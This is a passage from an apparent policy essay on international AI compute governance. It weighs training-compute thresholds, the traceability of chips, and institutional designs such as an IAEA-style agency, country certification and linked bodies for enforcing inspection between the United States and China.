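| H100 equivalents | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
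|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | A building that is hard to tell from others | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually a recognizable data center | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A data center that is difficult to hide | 7 hours | 290 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷, inspectors could concentrate on a few enormous facilities, mostly in the United States and China. If the limit were 10²⁴, somebody could break it within a month in almost any country that could obtain 1,000 chips, using a building that satellites would probably miss.

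Governments may have to lower the limit over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years. Better chips account for part of the fall, so the number of operations needed would decline more slowly than the cost. But better chips could also let developers fit the same computing power into a smaller building.

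Many chips are already hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, though many of these chips probably belong to small, harmless owners. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hid it.

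Openly released models further weaken the two-country argument. A health ministry can adapt an open model to answer patients' questions, and a criminal can adapt the same model to write fraudulent messages. A US–China limit on training would not affect models people have already downloaded. The two countries have the most influence over the largest future training runs, but every country needs to be able to deal with misuse.

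### Three designs, and what happens when a country refuses inspection

Some proposals combine wide membership with smaller groups that make decisions. We can compare them by asking how each would respond if a government refused to let inspectors visit a suspicious 10-megawatt building. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat the refusal itself as a violation, so the inspectors would not have to prove that the building contained an illegal model.

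Governments could model an AI agency on the IAEA, which has broad membership and a smaller governing board. Trager and colleagues explain that the board reserves seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology at the time. Similar rules at an AI agency would give the United States and China seats now and could add other countries as they caught up. If a government refused an inspection, the inspectors would report it to the board, which could refer the case to the UN Security Council.

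This would probably be too slow for AI, and Trager and colleagues describe the referral process as highly politicized. The United States and China could also veto any sanctions on themselves or their friends. An exact copy of the nuclear system would not inspect either country, because inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check the declarations of states without nuclear weapons.

Trager and colleagues prefer to certify whole countries. Their proposed International AI Organization would judge whether a country's laws and regulators met common standards, and each country's own regulators would deal with the companies. American secrets would mostly stay with American officials, and a small country without its own experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for it.

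In this design, the 10-megawatt building would usually be the national regulator's responsibility. If the government stopped the regulator from investigating, or would not let the organization check the regulator's work, the country could lose its certificate. Certified countries would then refuse to import goods made with its AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips. Their own laws would already require these restrictions, so they would not need to vote on sanctions each time. Under a stricter version, a country that failed to enforce the restrictions would lose its own certificate.

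The trade rules would be hard to apply. So many companies now use AI to write software or design products that customs officials would struggle to decide which goods to stop. Trager and colleagues also admit that if an important state left the stricter version, others might follow until the system weakened or collapsed.

In a system of linked bodies, separate institutions would do different tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an extreme version of this division. Many countries would ban advanced AI development outside one secure international facility, but only a carefully selected group would do the most sensitive research inside it. All members would share the benefits and deny advanced chips to any country that broke the ban.

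A less ambitious system could use existing bodies. If a country refused inspection, a UN office could publish the refusal, chip-producing countries could stop deliveries, and a development fund could suspend its payments for computing equipment. But each might wait for another to act. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that deliveries would stop 30 days after a refusal unless they voted to continue them.

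All three designs could put real pressure on a country that imports its chips and sells its products abroad, but much less on the United States or China. Few countries could afford to stop buying everything made with American AI, and China has its own chipmakers and a huge domestic market. If either refused inspection, the most serious consequence would probably be that the other stopped observing the limits too. That would deter a refusal only if both governments wanted the agreement to survive.

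### Who would divide the tasks

Somebody has to decide which body does what, and that decision could revive the whole argument about leadership. If the UN General Assembly assigned the tasks, the United States would see it as the global governance it has rejected. If the United States and its allies assigned them, China could reasonably complain that other countries had chosen its role for it.

Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organization they propose should belong to the United Nations, because powerful countries have different interests in AI regulation. They suggest it could instead be an independent non-profit body, like the one that manages internet domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and other groups. These alternatives are not politically neutral either, since China has long wanted governments to be in charge of internet policy.

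Some tasks don't need an overall decision. Tanner and colleagues count major AI meetings run by the G7 and the United Nations, and one that China was about to host, all within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. The bodies behind such meetings can use one another's work without a common charter. For example, WAICO could adopt the safety institutes' testing methods, and both could use the UN panel's evidence. If two bodies translate the same test or train the same officials, they waste some money but do little harm.

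Verification would require the United States and China to agree on a single set of checks, because rival inspectorates could let each government choose the more lenient one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would verify each other's enforcement, who would run the system, and how its members would respond to a violation.

Of these designs, Washington might object least to country certification, since American regulators would keep their authority over American companies. But Kratsios's objection to new global governance structures would still apply to an organization that could declare American regulation inadequate. The administration has been more willing to tolerate bodies that only assess evidence or share warnings.

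China's government would want the United Nations to have a substantial role, and would ask what it would gain from a safety certificate. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips. The United States could therefore certify that China's safety rules were adequate and still refuse to sell it chips for military reasons, which Beijing would see as the existing export controls with an inspection added.

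A small trial could show whether the two governments were willing to go further. Each could choose one data center with no secret models and let technicians from the other country try to confirm how many chips it had and what the chips were being used for. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and deliberate attempts to defeat the checks. The trial would reveal very little about either country's best AI, so a refusal to take part would suggest that secrecy was not the only obstacle.
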